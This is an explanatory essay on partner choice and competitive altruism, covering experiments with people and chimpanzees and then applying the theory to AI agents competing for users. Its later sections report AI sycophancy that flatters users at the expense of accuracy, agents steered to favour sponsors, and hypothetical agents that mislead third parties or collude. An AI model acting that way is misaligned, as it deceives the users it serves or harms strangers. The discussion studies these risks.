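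Under partner choice, Cara needs someone to work with and picks Anna, because a person who helped Ben will probably do her share. Cara doesn't have to give anything up to do this. If the work brings each of them 4, Anna nets 3 after subtracting the 1 she gave Ben, and Cara gains the full 4. *Why humans might help strangers* also notes that a productive partnership can itself compensate the helper, without any investment by the chooser.

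The two explanations also make different predictions. Indirect reciprocity requires that help benefit somebody, but an act can attract partners without benefiting anyone, as long as they learn something from it about the actor. Under indirect reciprocity, people who help also have no particular reason to outdo each other. Roberts and colleagues add that indirect reciprocity cannot explain gifts to charity, because donors give regardless of whether the recipients have helped anyone.

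Partner choice is vulnerable because it relies on past generosity to predict future behaviour. Generosity may predict behaviour because it reflects a lasting ability, a lasting stake in the other person's welfare, or habits that are hard to change. If Anna could easily be kind to Ben on Monday and cheat Cara on Tuesday, Cara would learn little from watching how she treated Ben.

*Reputation-based partner choice is an effective alternative to indirect reciprocity*, by Sylwester and Roberts, compares how well the two mechanisms restore cooperation in groups where individual and common interests conflict. Roberts and colleagues cite experimental evidence that partner choice gives people a stronger reason to build a reputation than indirect reciprocity does. They also doubt that people in large societies know the reputations of strangers they will deal with only once. Roberts is not a neutral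 judge, because he invented one of the two theories. The argument about strangers is a good one for most of human history, though online ratings now supply this information about sellers and drivers.

### Do people give more when someone can choose them?

*Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (Barclay and Willer, 2007) tested the idea with two players and an onlooker. Each player could give up to 10 dollars, and the experimenters doubled the gifts. The onlooker then played the same game with one of the two.

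In one condition, the onlooker knew nothing about the earlier gifts and the pairing was random. In another, the pairing was still random, but the onlooker knew what both players had given. In the last, the onlooker knew this and could choose a partner. The comparison between the last two conditions matters most, because a generous player may get better treatment even from an onlooker who had no choice, but could win the partner through generosity only in the last condition.

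Players gave more when the onlooker could choose between them, and onlookers picked the more generous player more often. Barclay and Willer also found that people became more sceptical of generosity when a dishonest player had more to gain by it, and concluded that people sometimes fake generosity when conditions allow. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024) reports that a similar experiment by Herrmann and colleagues found that eight-year-olds gave more when they might be chosen, but five-year-olds did not.

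Giving more than a rival makes sense only if the resulting partnership makes up for the extra contribution. Roberts and colleagues conclude that people who contribute more get into more profitable partnerships. They base this on several experiments with this two-stage design, including one that Sylwester and Roberts published in 2010. How much generous people profit overall depends on how long the partnership lasts. If someone gives 3 units more than they otherwise would, and a better partner is worth 1 unit more per round, they need more than three rounds with that partner to gain. In a laboratory the experimenter sets the number of rounds, so a profit there shows that generosity *can* be a good investment, but not how often it is one elsewhere.

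The main result has also been hard to replicate. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) recruited 2,253 people online. Some divided 50 cents with another person, either equally or keeping 45 cents for themselves. A third person, who had their own 50 cents, could then spend up to 45 cents in response. In one version the money compensated the victim of an unfair division, and in another it fined the person responsible, cent for cent.

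A bystander later played a trust game with one of two such third parties. The bystander could send any part of 30 cents, the experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the third party decided how much to return. As in the 2007 experiment, the bystander either didn't know what the two third parties had spent, knew but couldn't choose between them, or knew and could choose.

Batistoni and colleagues found that third parties spent more on both helping and fining when bystanders would learn about it, but found no clear further increase when bystanders could also choose whom to deal with. As the theory predicts, bystanders preferred the bigger spender, especially when the spending was on help, and sent bigger spenders more money. Those who had spent more were also more trustworthy.

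So choosers rewarded generosity, but candidates did not clearly compete to provide it. One reason may be that even a bystander who could not choose between third parties still decided how much to send, so third parties already had a reason to impress them. Participants may also have missed the difference between the two conditions, which was only a few words in the instructions. Almost half the third parties got at least one of the eight comprehension questions wrong. The incentive was not negligible. A third party who was trusted with all 30 cents and returned half would keep 45 cents, so raising the chance of selection from one half to certainty was worth up to 22.5 cents. But the evidence that people give more in front of an audience is now better than the evidence that they try to outbid a rival. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* gives some support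 for competition. It reports an experiment with repeated contributions to a common fund, in which cooperation rose when players could be selected.

Choosers also consider how willing a partner is to share, not only how much they give. A rich person who gives 10 out of 100 has given more than a poor person who gives 5 out of 10, but has shown less willingness to share. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) let people choose between partners who differed in wealth and fairness. When two partners were equally fair, choosers typically preferred the richer one. But they preferred a poor and fair partner to a rich and stingy one, most of all when wealth was likely to change. That makes sense, because a stingy partner who loses their money has neither wealth nor much willingness to share.

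### Donations on public display

Online fundraising pages let researchers look for the same competition outside the laboratory, because each donor can see what earlier donors gave. Raihani and Smith studied such pages in 2015. According to Roberts and colleagues, they found that when men made large donations to attractive women who were raising money, other men responded with large donations of their own. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues add that this did not happen when the fundraiser was a man or a less attractive woman.

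That comparison helps rule out the simpler explanation that donors were just taking an earlier donation as a guide to what is normal. People often do this, but we would expect them to do it whoever is raising the money. Attractive fundraisers may still differ in other ways, such as having more friends who compete with each other about everything.

The men were probably not calculating their chances with a woman they might never meet. A habit of competing in front of attractive women could persist because generosity helps men find partners in general. In a doctoral thesis, Barclay (2005) found that women considered altruistic men more desirable for long-term relationships than men whose altruism they knew nothing about. The donations are evidence that men compete through generosity, but they don't show that anyone chose a man because of what he gave.

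### Chimpanzees that bid with grapes

Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues looked for competitive altruism in chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo, using a version of the ultimatum game. In the usual game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Here two proposers each had a tray of eight grapes and could use a stick to push some of them towards the responder. The responder then slid a door to take one of the offers. The chosen proposer got the rest of its tray, and the other got nothing. In control sessions, only one proposer could make an offer.

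When Roth and colleagues had people play a game like this, with several proposers competing for one responder, offers rose quickly. Chimpanzee responders took the larger offer 88 percent of the time, which rewarded higher bids. But chimpanzee proposers offered no more overall when they had a rival, averaging about 2.5 grapes with one and 3 without, although the researchers had predicted that a rival would raise offers.

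The trend within a session did differ. With a rival, a chimpanzee's last offer had a 57 percent chance of being higher than its first, compared with 37 percent without one. This could reflect competition, but first offers were also lower with a rival (2.3 grapes instead of 3.5), which left more room to rise.

The chimpanzees also raised their offers more often after a rejection (51 percent of the time) than after an acceptance (29 percent). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because responders mostly reject the smaller offer, and a small offer is likely to be followed by a larger one even if the proposer offers a random number of grapes each time. If responders always took the larger offer and no two offers were ever equal, random proposers would raise their offers two times in three after a rejection and one time in three after an acceptance. Equal offers would lower both figures to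 roughly those of the chimpanzees.

Better evidence comes from trials in which one proposer moved second and could see the first offer. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues estimated how often one offer would beat another by chance, given that the chimpanzees generally preferred to make small offers. By the final session, second movers that had lost the previous trial outbid an offer of four grapes 44 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance. They outbid an offer of five only 19 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent by chance. Some of them seem to have taken the rival's offer into account, and to have been less willing to outbid it when doing so would leave them with two grapes or fewer.

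The design shows bidding but leaves out reputation, because the responder took grapes and did not choose a later partner based on what it had seen. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues accept that the task could equally be described as bargaining. A losing proposer also gave nothing away, since it would have lost its tray whatever it had offered, whereas the losing player in Barclay and Willer's game had already made the gift. The study included only seven chimpanzees, five of which made offers.

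### Why generosity does not rise without limit

If the better offer always wins, it is unclear why giving ever stops rising. *Why cooperation is not running away* (Geoffroy, Baumard and André, 2019) examines how much cooperation should result when candidates compete to be chosen. For example, suppose that giving a partner g units is worth 10 × g to the partner and takes g²/2 from the giver, so each additional unit takes more from the giver than the last.

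| Units each partner gives | Value of the partner's gift | Loss from one's own gift | Net gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 15 | 150 | 112.5 | 37.5 |
| 20 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Two partners do best if each gives 10 units. But a chooser who compares candidates gains 10 from every further unit a candidate gives and bears none of the loss. If most candidates give 10 units and a few give 11, the chooser does better to hold out for a candidate who gives 11, provided that the search takes less than the extra 10 in value. Those who give only 10 then have trouble finding partners, so the usual gift rises to 11. Choosers then face the same comparison between 11 and 12 units, and so on up the table.

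Geoffroy and colleagues found that this escalation can leave individuals no better off than if they had never cooperated. In the table this happens at 20 units. The all-pay auction had the same result, but partly because the losing candidate's gift was wasted.

Difficult searches limit the escalation. If a search lowers a chooser's payoff by 30, the chooser should hold out only for a candidate who gives at least three units more, and there may be very few of those. In a published recommendation of the paper, a reviewer mentions another limit. As under Out-for-Tat, those still looking for partners are less generous than the population as a whole, so a chooser gains less by leaving a partner and should demand less.

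Geoffroy and colleagues' main answer is that people can match what they demand from a partner to what they give. Suppose everyone gives 15 units and insists on 15. Someone who cuts back to 10 will find no partner, even though both members of a pair would be better off at 10. But if those who give less also accept less, two people who each give 10 can pair up, and both net 50 instead of 37.5. People then compete to form the best partnership, and outbidding others no longer helps.

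Easy searching helps in this second model, because people who prefer moderate giving have to find each other. As the difficulty of changing partners approaches zero, cooperation settles at the level that is best for both partners, which is 10 units in the table. Geoffroy and colleagues think this could explain why people often care whether help is worth the trouble. For example, most people would be embarrassed if a friend missed a week's work to help them move a sofa.

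The solution requires enough partners of the right kind. It would not have helped the two shadowbirds, because they were competing for one snake, and a bird that preferred a shorter tail had no less demanding snake to turn to. Extravagant giving is therefore most likely where many candidates compete for a few choosers who don't have to compete themselves.

Sometimes individuals have no reason to compete for partners. Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, simulated 100 individuals that moved freely between patches of food, each best shared by two. Individuals could see how cooperative the others on a patch had been. They evolved to give more than was in their immediate interest only if there were at least 50 patches, enough for everyone to share with one partner. With fewer patches, each one was already crowded and another arrival made things worse, so individuals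 gained nothing by looking generous to attract one.

Larger groups were even less favourable to generosity. When patches were best for three or more individuals, generosity beyond immediate self-interest did not evolve in the simulations by Ecoffet and colleagues, because one individual's effort made little difference to how attractive the patch was. They suggest that this is why nobody has shown that animals hunting in groups, such as chimpanzees, cooperate to impress potential partners, though they acknowledge that such behaviour may be hard to detect.

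### Useless gifts and attacks on generous rivals

If people give partly to attract partners, they should give less when nobody can choose them or when nobody is watching. Giving was lower without partner choice in Barclay and Willer's experiment, and lower without an audience in Batistoni and colleagues' experiment. In *Strategies for cooperation in biological markets, especially for humans*, Barclay (2013) also predicts that people competing for partners will sometimes help when no help is needed, and will attack or suppress the helpfulness of others.

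Unneeded help can still attract partners because an observer often sees the sacrifice better than the benefit. Two people who each give up a Saturday may look equally generous, although one repaired a neighbour's roof and the other stood in a crowd holding a bucket, perhaps seen by more people. Roberts and colleagues mention experiments in which a group received a benefit only if contributions reached a threshold. People contributed even when their own contribution could make no difference, apparently because they wanted others to see them contribute.

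A gift can work better in courtship if the recipient has no use for it. Roberts and colleagues cite a model in which selection favours gifts that are expensive for the giver but worthless to the recipient, because a valuable gift would attract recipients who want only the gift.

Why do people show off by helping, when burning money would also prove that they could spare it? Roberts and colleagues suggest that observers first paid attention to helpful acts because these predicted who would be a good partner, and that helpers then began to exaggerate them. Waste is less of a problem when the chooser receives the gift and wants it, as the chimpanzees wanted grapes, and more likely when a donor gives to one person to impress another.

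People attack generous rivals because choosers compare candidates. A candidate can come first by giving more, or by making a rival give less or look worse. If a rival gives 6 units, outbidding them takes more than 6, while spreading a rumour about their motives might take 1. The attack is also worse for everyone else, because outbidding adds to what others receive.

In a 2018 experiment by Pleasant and Barclay, players contributed to a common fund and could punish one another. Players punished generous contributors more when competing to be chosen as partners for a later game than when no such game followed. Competition to be chosen can therefore make generosity risky as well as rewarding, and people who expect to be punished for standing out have a reason to give about as much as everyone else.

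Gossip is a less direct way to damage a rival. In the common-fund experiment with gossip, people who cooperated sent more honest messages than those who did not. People who lied also tended to distance themselves from the information, as someone might by saying "I only heard this". A chooser might therefore trust gossip more if it comes from known cooperators, but a dishonest rival would then gain by cooperating at first and lying when the gossip mattered.

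### Does partner choice produce concern or its appearance?

Choosers want partners who will help when it is inconvenient and nobody is watching, but most of the help they see is given in front of others. Researchers disagree about whether selection by these choosers favours people who really care about others or people who are good at appearing to care.

Competition to be chosen may favor appearing generous over being generous, because someone who helps only in front of potential partners gets the same reputation as someone who always helps, with less effort. Barclay and Willer's finding that people sometimes fake generosity fits this argument, as does the drop in giving when the audience is gone.

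Baumard, André and Sperber, who trace the sense of fairness to partner choice, argue that the best way to seem moral may be to be moral, because someone who only pretends has to judge correctly when nobody will find out. Suppose helping uses up 1 unit of benefit, and a refusal that became known would end a partnership worth 50 units. Refusing in private is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 2 percent. Gossip makes it hard to be that sure, and constantly working out the odds takes effort. Someone who cares about others loses a little by helping when a refusal would have stayed secret, but avoids the rare loss of a valuable partnership.

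The argument weakens as helping takes more from the helper. If the private help would take 20 instead of 1, refusing is the better choice unless the chance of discovery is above 40 percent. So this kind of selection explains everyday decency better than it explains large secret sacrifices.

Helping can also be less of a sacrifice for someone who cares about the recipient. *Cooperating to show that you care* treats a sacrifice made to help someone as a signal that the helper has a stake in that person's welfare. Suppose helping takes 10 from the helper and is worth 20 to a friend, and the helper gains 40 percent of what the friend gains, perhaps because the two depend on each other. The helper gets 8 back and loses only 2, while someone with no stake in the friend loses all 10. If the trust won by helping is worth 5, only the person with a stake should help. Help is then informative for the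 same reason as displays that are harder for poor candidates to make. But the concern it reveals is for a particular person and may not extend to strangers.

Choosers seem to look for motives. In *Maimonides' Ladder*, De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues asked people to judge charitable gifts. Participants thought a gift most charitable when neither donor nor beneficiary knew who the other was, less so when the donor knew the beneficiary, and still less so when the beneficiary knew the donor, who could then expect something in return. Roberts and colleagues report that some people hide their good deeds or avoid helping in public, since ostentatious generosity can look strategic. But a donor who is never discovered attracts no partners. Anonymity also makes faking harder but not impossible, because a pretender could arrange for others to discover a "secret" gift.

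In Batistoni and colleagues' experiment, generous people were on average more trustworthy in a later game where they could gain by exploiting someone. This is evidence against their generosity being only for display, because people who were just pretending should have taken the money. However, the sums were small, and the trust game came soon after the generosity.

If people are generous mainly to attract partners, they should be more generous where partners are easier to change. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* tested this using relational mobility, a measure of how freely people can form and leave relationships. Some kinds of prosocial behaviour were more common in countries with higher mobility, but reciprocity, general trust, collective action and moral judgements had no positive relationship with it. The paper presents this as a challenge to partner choice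 as an explanation of human cooperation. The results are a stronger challenge to the view that people adjust their generosity to the market they live in, because a concern for others that evolved long ago, when people everywhere chose their partners, could be much the same in every country today.

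## What the theory predicts when AI agents compete for users

People can now choose among AI agents, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks, much as a choosy client fish picks among cleaning stations. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) treats users as the demand side of a market, moving between competing agents based on past experience. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) applies biological markets directly to people and AI, but adds that the comparison is structural, since AI is not literally another species.

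| Biological market | AI agents competing for users |
|---|---|
| Chooser | A user, or an employer or program that chooses for the user |
| Candidate | An AI agent |
| What the candidate gives | Answers, advice and completed tasks |
| What it gets | Payment, data and further use, all of which go to its provider |
| Outside option | A rival agent, another person, or doing the task unaided |
| Sanction | Using the agent less, or cancelling |
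| What selection copies or drops | A prompt, a model version or a firm's product |

The comparison is loosest in the last row. A cleaner fish that loses clients eats less and probably leaves fewer offspring. When an agent loses users, the effect depends on what its provider, the company that runs it, does next. The provider may rewrite the prompt (the agent's standing instructions) in an afternoon, spend months training a new version of the model, or withdraw the product. It can also copy a rival's successful prompt. Copying spreads improvements much faster than inheritance does, but makes the rivals more alike.

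Partner choice theory suggests four predictions about AI agents that compete for users. Users' ability to choose should keep agents cooperative only if users can switch easily, and it should have little effect if rival agents run on the same model. It should improve the behavior that users can observe, but it will probably not protect third parties.

### Leaving has to be cheap

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) predicts that an AI vendor will do less to prevent harm when the companies that buy its systems would find it hard to leave. In the paper's model, the vendor decides how much to do to prevent harm, and the customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring produces evidence that helps the customer recover some of its losses and helps a regulator penalize the vendor. A customer that would find it hard to switch vendors can do less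 with this evidence, so it monitors less, and the vendor has less reason to prevent harm.

In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing. The vendor reduces it to 0.37 when switching is hard and to 0.27 when switching is fairly easy. Solving the same equations for a customer that can switch freely gives 0.21, so the option to leave lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Adding independent audits to fairly easy switching brings the probability to zero. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example distinguishes two obstacles for customers, who may be unable to leave or may lack evidence that they should.

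Ordinary users seem to move between AI assistants fairly freely. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43 percent used different main assistants for different tasks. Claude was the main assistant of only 7 percent of users but handled a third of coding tasks, so users can drop an agent for one kind of work and keep it for another. Still, more than half used one main assistant for every task the survey asked about.

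Switching models takes more work for companies than for individual users. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists the permissions, connections to other software, stored prompts and internal tests that a firm may have to redo when it changes models. It concludes that these obstacles slow switching without preventing it, especially when another model is much better value.

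It is unclear whether users will find it easier to leave. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents can do the tedious work of moving a user's data and settings, so the main remaining obstacle to switching is information the user can't take along. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) predicts that shared technical standards will make switching easier, while agents' stored memories of their users will make it harder.

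Easy switching can also help an agent that serves users poorly, just as it helps defectors that move from partner to partner, unless a bad record makes it harder for the agent to attract new users.

### Rival agents have to differ

The prediction about shared models is an inference from the variance condition, that partner choice favours cooperation only while partners differ. If ten agents with different names run on one model and give the same bad advice, a user gains nothing by switching among them, so none of the ten providers loses users because of the advice.

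Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models came from the same company or shared a basic design. The errors of more accurate models were also more correlated, even across companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together.

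*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much difference this makes when someone combines answers. Small models estimated quantities they could not look up. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so averaging 30 models reduced random error only as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, which by the same formula makes 30 of them equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. Changing models therefore adds some variety, but much less than the number of models suggests.

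These studies measured mistakes, but users also care about conduct. Two agents on the same model can behave very differently if their providers give them different instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent whose provider has told it to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. A rival provider could run the same model without that instruction, and users would have good reason to prefer that provider's agent. When agents share a model, users can therefore choose only between the things providers can change around it, such as prompts, tools and prices.

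### Users get more of what they can observe

If users reward the qualities they can see, providers can be expected to focus on those and may neglect hidden ones. This is mostly an inference from Holmström and Milgrom's argument about unmeasured tasks, but Burnat and Davidson derive a version of it for vendors. In their model, customers insist on a minimum standard of documentation and openness to inspection. The vendor meets that standard exactly but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society, which they call proxy compliance.

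With chatbots, the quality users can see may be how pleasant a conversation feels. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophancy increased people's trust in the system, which gives developers a reason to keep it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6 percent of people who had tried three styles of AI chose the sycophantic one.

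A user could let another AI agent choose, but these agents have weaknesses too. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), a few sentences describing a candidate's personality moved its share of selections from 0 to 100 percent, although its stated abilities stayed the same. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), some purchasing agents always accepted the first offer they received. Sellers dealing with such agents would compete to answer quickly, because a better offer that arrived second would lose.

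### Third parties have no say

According to the theory, partner choice gives candidates a reason to please choosers but no reason to avoid harming anyone else. Ants and the aphids they guard both gain from their trade, but the plant the aphids feed on gets weaker. AI agents that compete for users could harm third parties in the same way. Suppose one negotiating agent gains 10 for its user by misleading a stranger, who loses 30, while an honest agent gains 8 for its user without any loss to the stranger. A user who cares only about their own gain picks the first agent, though the user and the stranger together would be 28 better off with the second.

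The prediction is inferred from the theory, but legal scholars have independently raised a similar concern. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues against building agents with "single-minded loyalty" to their users, and mentions collusion between agents among the harms that policymakers will have to consider. *AI Agents and the Law* also discusses how an agent's loyalty to its user can harm a third party.

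Users may care about strangers. They may also treat an agent's dishonesty towards others as a warning about how it will treat them, just as people pick partners who were generous to someone else. But that inference fails if the agent is reliably loyal to its own user and ruthless with everyone else, which is technically possible.

### How biased advisers can add up to a good one

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) make the strongest formal case for competition. Alignment usually means getting one AI system to pursue what people want from it. Collina and colleagues ask whether a user can do well when several providers compete and none shares her goals.

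In the model, the user has to choose an action, a, without knowing the state of the world, y. She might be a doctor choosing a drug without being sure what illness the patient has. Her utility u(a, y) measures how good the result is for her, from 0 to 1. Each provider has its own utility U(a, y), which also depends on her action. The providers have information that she lacks, and each commits in advance to a rule for how its agent will converse.

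Market alignment holds if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and every state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Some weighted mix of the providers' goals, plus a constant, has to match the user's goals to within ε. The constant is harmless because adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which one is best. No single provider's goals have to be close to the user's, and nobody in the market has to know the weights.

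Collina and colleagues give the example of medical advisers sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs and two advisers. Each adviser cares about the patient but adds 0.2 to the value of its sponsor's drug.

| Option | Value to the patient | Value to adviser A | Value to adviser B | Average of the advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

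Adviser A prefers the wrong drug for this patient. But the two advisers' average value for each drug is 0.1 above the patient's, so c = −0.1 gives an exact match and ε is zero.

This depends on every option having a sponsor. If the patient could also rest and take no drug, the average would add 0.1 to each drug and nothing to resting. Adding the best constant, −0.05, would still leave an error of 0.05 for every option, and no other weights would do better.

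Now suppose both advisers instead add 0.2 to whatever keeps the patient using their apps longer. Every weighted average also adds 0.2 to longer use, so no weighting removes the bias. The smallest possible ε is 0.1, and a hundred more advisers with the same bias would not reduce it. Competition in this model works because the providers' biases conflict.

### The game in which the user picks one provider

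Collina and colleagues prove their most general result for a game they call the Best-AI Selection Game. Providers first commit to how their agents will behave. The user then works out how well she would do with each agent alone and uses only the best one. In every Nash equilibrium, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned provider.

The example of the two drug companies shows why. Suppose adviser A recommends drug A to everyone, and the doctor uses it because adviser B is even worse. B can win her over by giving honest advice. Patients who do better on drug A still get it, but the others now get drug B, as B's sponsor wanted. Once B is honest, A cannot win the doctor back, because nothing it could offer her is better than honest advice.

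The general proof has the same structure. If the user's result fell short of the ideal by more than 2ε, any provider could win her by offering ideal advice. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing so, so none of them prefers the ideal result to the current one. The ideal result therefore scores no higher than the current one on a weighted mix of their goals. But that mix matches the user's goals to within ε, so the ideal result can be better for her by at most 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.

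When resting is an unsponsored option, 2ε is 0.1, so the doctor's patients could do up to 0.1 worse than under ideal advice. They could do up to 0.2 worse with two advisers that both favour longer use.

Providers in this model gain from what the user does even if she uses a rival's agent. A drug company, for example, profits from a prescription no matter whose agent recommended it. But candidates in most biological markets gain only by being chosen, and so do providers that rely on subscriptions for income. Adding a fixed fee for being chosen would strengthen the result, because a rejected provider would then also gain the fee if it won the user over.

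Competition for users would also change the example of longer use. Suppose a provider earns 12 from a user it keeps online too long, 10 from one it advises honestly, and nothing from one who goes elsewhere. A provider without users would rather earn 10 than nothing, so honest advice can win users even though every provider prefers longer use. The theorem gives users little protection against a bias that all providers share, but competition might protect them if they can tell which agent is wasting their time.

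In two other results, the user can consult all the agents before deciding. In the first, she again gets within 2ε of the ideal if a perfectly aligned agent could lead her to the best action, for instance by telling her everything it knows. The second requires only that such an agent could teach her roughly how good each action is, but it adds other conditions. She must report her beliefs honestly throughout the conversation and choose better actions more often than worse ones, without always choosing the best. Her information and the agents' must also overlap enough that neither is useful only in combination with the other. This second guarantee has error terms besides 2ε, one of which shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

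### Why the advisers have to respond to each other

Collina and colleagues show that a user who asks several biased advisers and combines their answers may not get the same benefit. In one example, a judge knows that a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A correct verdict is worth 2 to her and a wrong one 1. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, and each gains more if that verdict is correct. Their payoffs add up exactly to the judge's.

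Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor says nothing useful, because the judge would convict on the odds alone. The defence lawyer calls all of the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent. A defendant with that label is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for the judge to acquit. The judge gets 5/3 on average, no more than if she had convicted everyone without listening to either lawyer.

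The prosecutor now has a reason to change what he tells the judge. He gets 2/3 on average, because half of the guilty defendants go free. If he instead tells the truth about every defendant, the judge convicts all the guilty ones, and he gets 4/3 while she gets 2, the most she can get. The benefit therefore comes from providers adjusting to one another, and a user who merely collects opinions from agents designed in isolation may miss it.

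### What the user must know and what providers must keep to

All these results assume that the user knows how each agent behaves. They also assume that she uses the agents optimally and draws the right conclusions from what they tell her, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is demanding. The doctor in the example has to know how often each adviser recommends the wrong drug, but when a patient recovers slowly on drug A, she can't see how fast he would have recovered on drug B.

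The selection result can hold even if the user somewhat misjudges how well she would do with each agent. Suppose her estimate for any agent may be wrong by up to e. A provider offering ideal advice is still sure to win her if she is currently more than 2e below the ideal. The rest of the proof still holds, so her loss is at most 2ε or 2e, whichever is larger. If e is 0.15, she could lose up to 0.3 even in a market whose goals match hers perfectly.

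Users know most about agents they already use. Zou found that 76 percent of Claude's users ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 41 percent of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude through use, though people who already trusted it may also have been more likely to start using it. If Zou is right, many users are choosing between one agent they know and several they know mainly by reputation, whereas the user in the model has evaluated them all.

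The results also hold only if providers keep behaving as they did when the user evaluated them. Collina and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that a trained model is expensive to change and behaves according to fixed numerical weights. But a provider can change the instructions around a model at any time. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) warns that companies that begin with agents devoted to their users may later make those agents serve the company, because they could profit from it. A provider could behave well during the user's trial period and add the sponsor's preference afterwards, much as some cleaner fish deceive bystanders.

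Collina and colleagues accept that commitment will become a less realistic assumption as agents remember more and change over time. A user could respond by evaluating agents continually and leaving when they behave worse, which again requires that leaving be easy.

### Tests on ethics, films and opinions

One reason to expect market alignment is that sponsors' interests conflict. Another is that developers may all aim at the user's goals but err in different directions, so that their errors cancel out. Collina and colleagues prove that, with enough independent attempts, this will happen with high probability. With ten actions and ten states, their formula requires 415 agents to guarantee an ε of 0.1 with 95 percent probability. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the proof assumes independent errors, and the studies of forecasts and estimates suggest that real models' errors are far from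 independent.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of agents can match a target better than any single agent does. In the ethics test, they asked GPT-4.1-mini to judge 1,000 scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated its scores as the user's goals. The agents were the same model run with 100 variations of that prompt. In the film test, the target was real viewers' average rating, and the agents were 100 variations of a prompt describing a typical viewer.

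The best weighted mix of all 100 agents had an average squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single agent's on ethics, and about 71 percent lower on films. The researchers fitted the weights to part of the data and tested the mix on the rest. The weights matter, because a simple average did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best single agent.

The ethics result is a partial exception to the prediction about shared models, because 100 prompts on one model varied enough that some mix of them was much better. But the same model also produced the target, so the test could not reveal a bias that the model has and people don't. The film test avoids this problem.

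In the third test, Collina and colleagues compared nine language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of individual Americans, sampling 50 people from each of four surveys. The best mix of models matched people better than the best single model did, and adding models generally improved the match.

All three tests measured average error, but the theorems require the match to hold in every case that matters. A mix can have low average error and still fail on the few questions where every provider has the same commercial interest. The agents in the tests were also not competing for users.

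Collina and colleagues simulated a simple version of the selection game with up to six providers to see the effect of competition itself. They used two invented sets of goals and one based on film ratings. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and often better. In most cases, adding a second provider was enough to improve her result significantly. The simulated user knew exactly what each provider offered, so the simulations test the reasoning about equilibrium but not the assumption about what users know.

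### One agent for everyone or a different one for each user

A real market has many users who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to such markets and finds that the outcome depends on whether providers can treat users differently.

Suppose two patients have the same illness, and only one of 20 treatments works for it. The right treatment is worth 1 to a patient, a wrong one 0 and no treatment 0.1. Guessing is worth 0.05 on average, so an uninformed patient takes no treatment. Provider A gains 0.25 if the first patient gets the right treatment and 0.75 if the second goes without. Provider B has the opposite preferences.

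If each provider must offer the same agent to everybody, both can end up revealing nothing. Each provider then gets 0.75 and each patient gets 0.1. A provider whose agent revealed the treatment would inform both patients and get only 0.25, so neither provider has a reason to change.

If providers can personalize their agents, A gains by informing the first patient and telling the second nothing, and B gains by doing the reverse. Both patients then learn the right treatment and get a payoff of 1, while each provider gets 0.25. The providers are now in a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the two shadowbirds, and the patients benefit as the snake did. Collina and colleagues compare this to Thisse and Vives's 1988 result that firms able to charge each customer a different price can compete away their profits.

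The general theorem assumes that each provider's goals divide into separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's goals are close to a weighted mix of the providers' parts that concern her. In the personalized market, every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned provider. This guarantee still holds for the other users when someone with unusual goals joins.

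The condition is stricter when each provider offers the same agent to everyone, as with models anybody can download. Each provider's goals must be close to a weighted mix of the users' own goals, so that it gains little by keeping anyone uninformed. Even then, a new user's arrival can leave an existing user worse off. In one example, the only provider wants the new user to stay uninformed, so it starts withholding information from everyone, and the existing user's utility falls from 1 to 2/3.

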